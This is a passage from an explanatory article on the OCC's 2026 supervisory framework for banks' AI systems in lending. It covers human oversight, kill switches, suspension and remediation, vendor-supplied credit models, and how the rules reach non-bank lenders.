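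The framework distinguishes between a person who approves each action in advance and one who monitors the system and can intervene. Only the second is practical for a lender as busy as Affirm. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt what the system does. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, also in National Law Review, adds that approving many cases may undermine oversight.

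Examiners may also look at how a bank would suspend a system. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that, for its more consequential or autonomous systems, a bank may document and test how it would contain a failure, suspend the system and keep operating. The bank may also specify in advance when suspension is required. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) says a bank can set testable limits for a system. An action outside those limits may count as a failure even if the result looks reasonable. For example, if a bank has approved an agent for loans of up to $5,000, a $20,000 loan is a failure even if the borrower repays it.

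According to the framework, a system can do harm while running without technical faults. A plan that starts the fallback only when the server goes down would be useless in that case.

Reversing a lending system's decisions is harder than suspending the system. Legal 500 reports that after what the OCC calls a "misfire", a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify the remedy. In the earlier example, where an index was too high for a month, the applicant with a baseline default probability of 10% paid three percentage points too much interest, so the bank owes her $300 on a one-year loan of $10,000. The bank can invite the people it wrongly refused to apply again, but some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher price or missed the chance to buy what they needed. The bank can find these people only if it stored their data and the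 version of the model that scored them.

According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework sets no new supervisory expectations, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown points out that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Banks can still use it to anticipate what examiners are likely to ask, and examiners had already been asking about shutdowns for months.

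Sources in the June Reuters report, carried by CNA, said examiners wanted banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, and were asking about contingency plans and kill switches. A second Reuters report, which Khaleej Times published on 13 October as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), said the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC were asking large, mid-size and smaller banks how they could shut down autonomous systems. Its sources were also anonymous, and the agencies declined to comment. One source said supervisors also wanted euro zone banks to be able to switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way, and that some firms still had significant gaps.

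A Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 banking professionals gives a rough idea of how prepared American banks are. In it, 72% named either kill switches or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they were least prepared. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents*, a vendor's blog post that cites the survey, concludes that nearly three in four banks aren't confident they could shut down a faulty system. That conclusion is too strong, because the figure combines two different problems and a bank's weakest area may still be adequate.

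### When the model belongs to a vendor

A bank that rents a credit model can stop using its scores, but it usually can't restore an earlier version of the model. If the vendor also runs the website where people apply, a bank that leaves the vendor loses its applicants too, and has nobody to assess with its fallback method.

A less drastic option is an overlay, which adjusts the model's predictions without changing the model. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may not disclose its code, data or methods, but still recommends that banks compare the model's predictions with what borrowers do. If the predictions are too low, the bank can raise them all without knowing how the model works, though this won't fix mistakes in how the model ranks borrowers.

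The vendor can also change the model without the bank noticing. Contracts can require advance notice of major changes and give the bank the right to test, restrict or end its use of the system. The November framework raises both points. Mayer Brown suggests that contracts also specify exactly when a vendor's agent must stop and ask a person. Banks may not get all of these terms. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), on managing the risks of outside suppliers, asks supervisors to consider what banks can realistically negotiate. It also reports that banks want to know how far they must supervise their vendors' own suppliers.

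A bank might hire a second vendor in case the first one fails, but if both products run on the same company's AI model, a problem with that model could affect both. The bank remains accountable for a system even if it has no contract with the company behind it, according to National Law Review.

A vendor can also suspend the model. If many banks share it, they all lose it at once, including banks whose borrowers it still scores accurately. Each bank therefore needs its own fallback, and copies of the decision records to answer complaints about past loans.

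### Lenders that are not banks

The OCC's framework covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. It would therefore cover Upstart's planned national bank, but not an online lender without such a charter. According to National Law Review, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued a separate AI examination framework in September. States license many non-bank lenders, but it is unclear whether state examiners will expect those lenders to have a kill switch.

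Federal credit law still requires non-bank lenders to give refused applicants their reasons. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act is due to require a safe way to stop high-risk systems, whether or not the lender is a bank.

A non-bank that lends through a partner bank may face similar demands indirectly. Mayer Brown predicts that banks will pass their supervisors' expectations on to partners in lending programmes. A company that lends its own money has no partner bank to do this. Its investors can force it to stop by refusing to fund or buy its loans, but they do so to protect their own money and have no duty to provide its applicants with a fallback.
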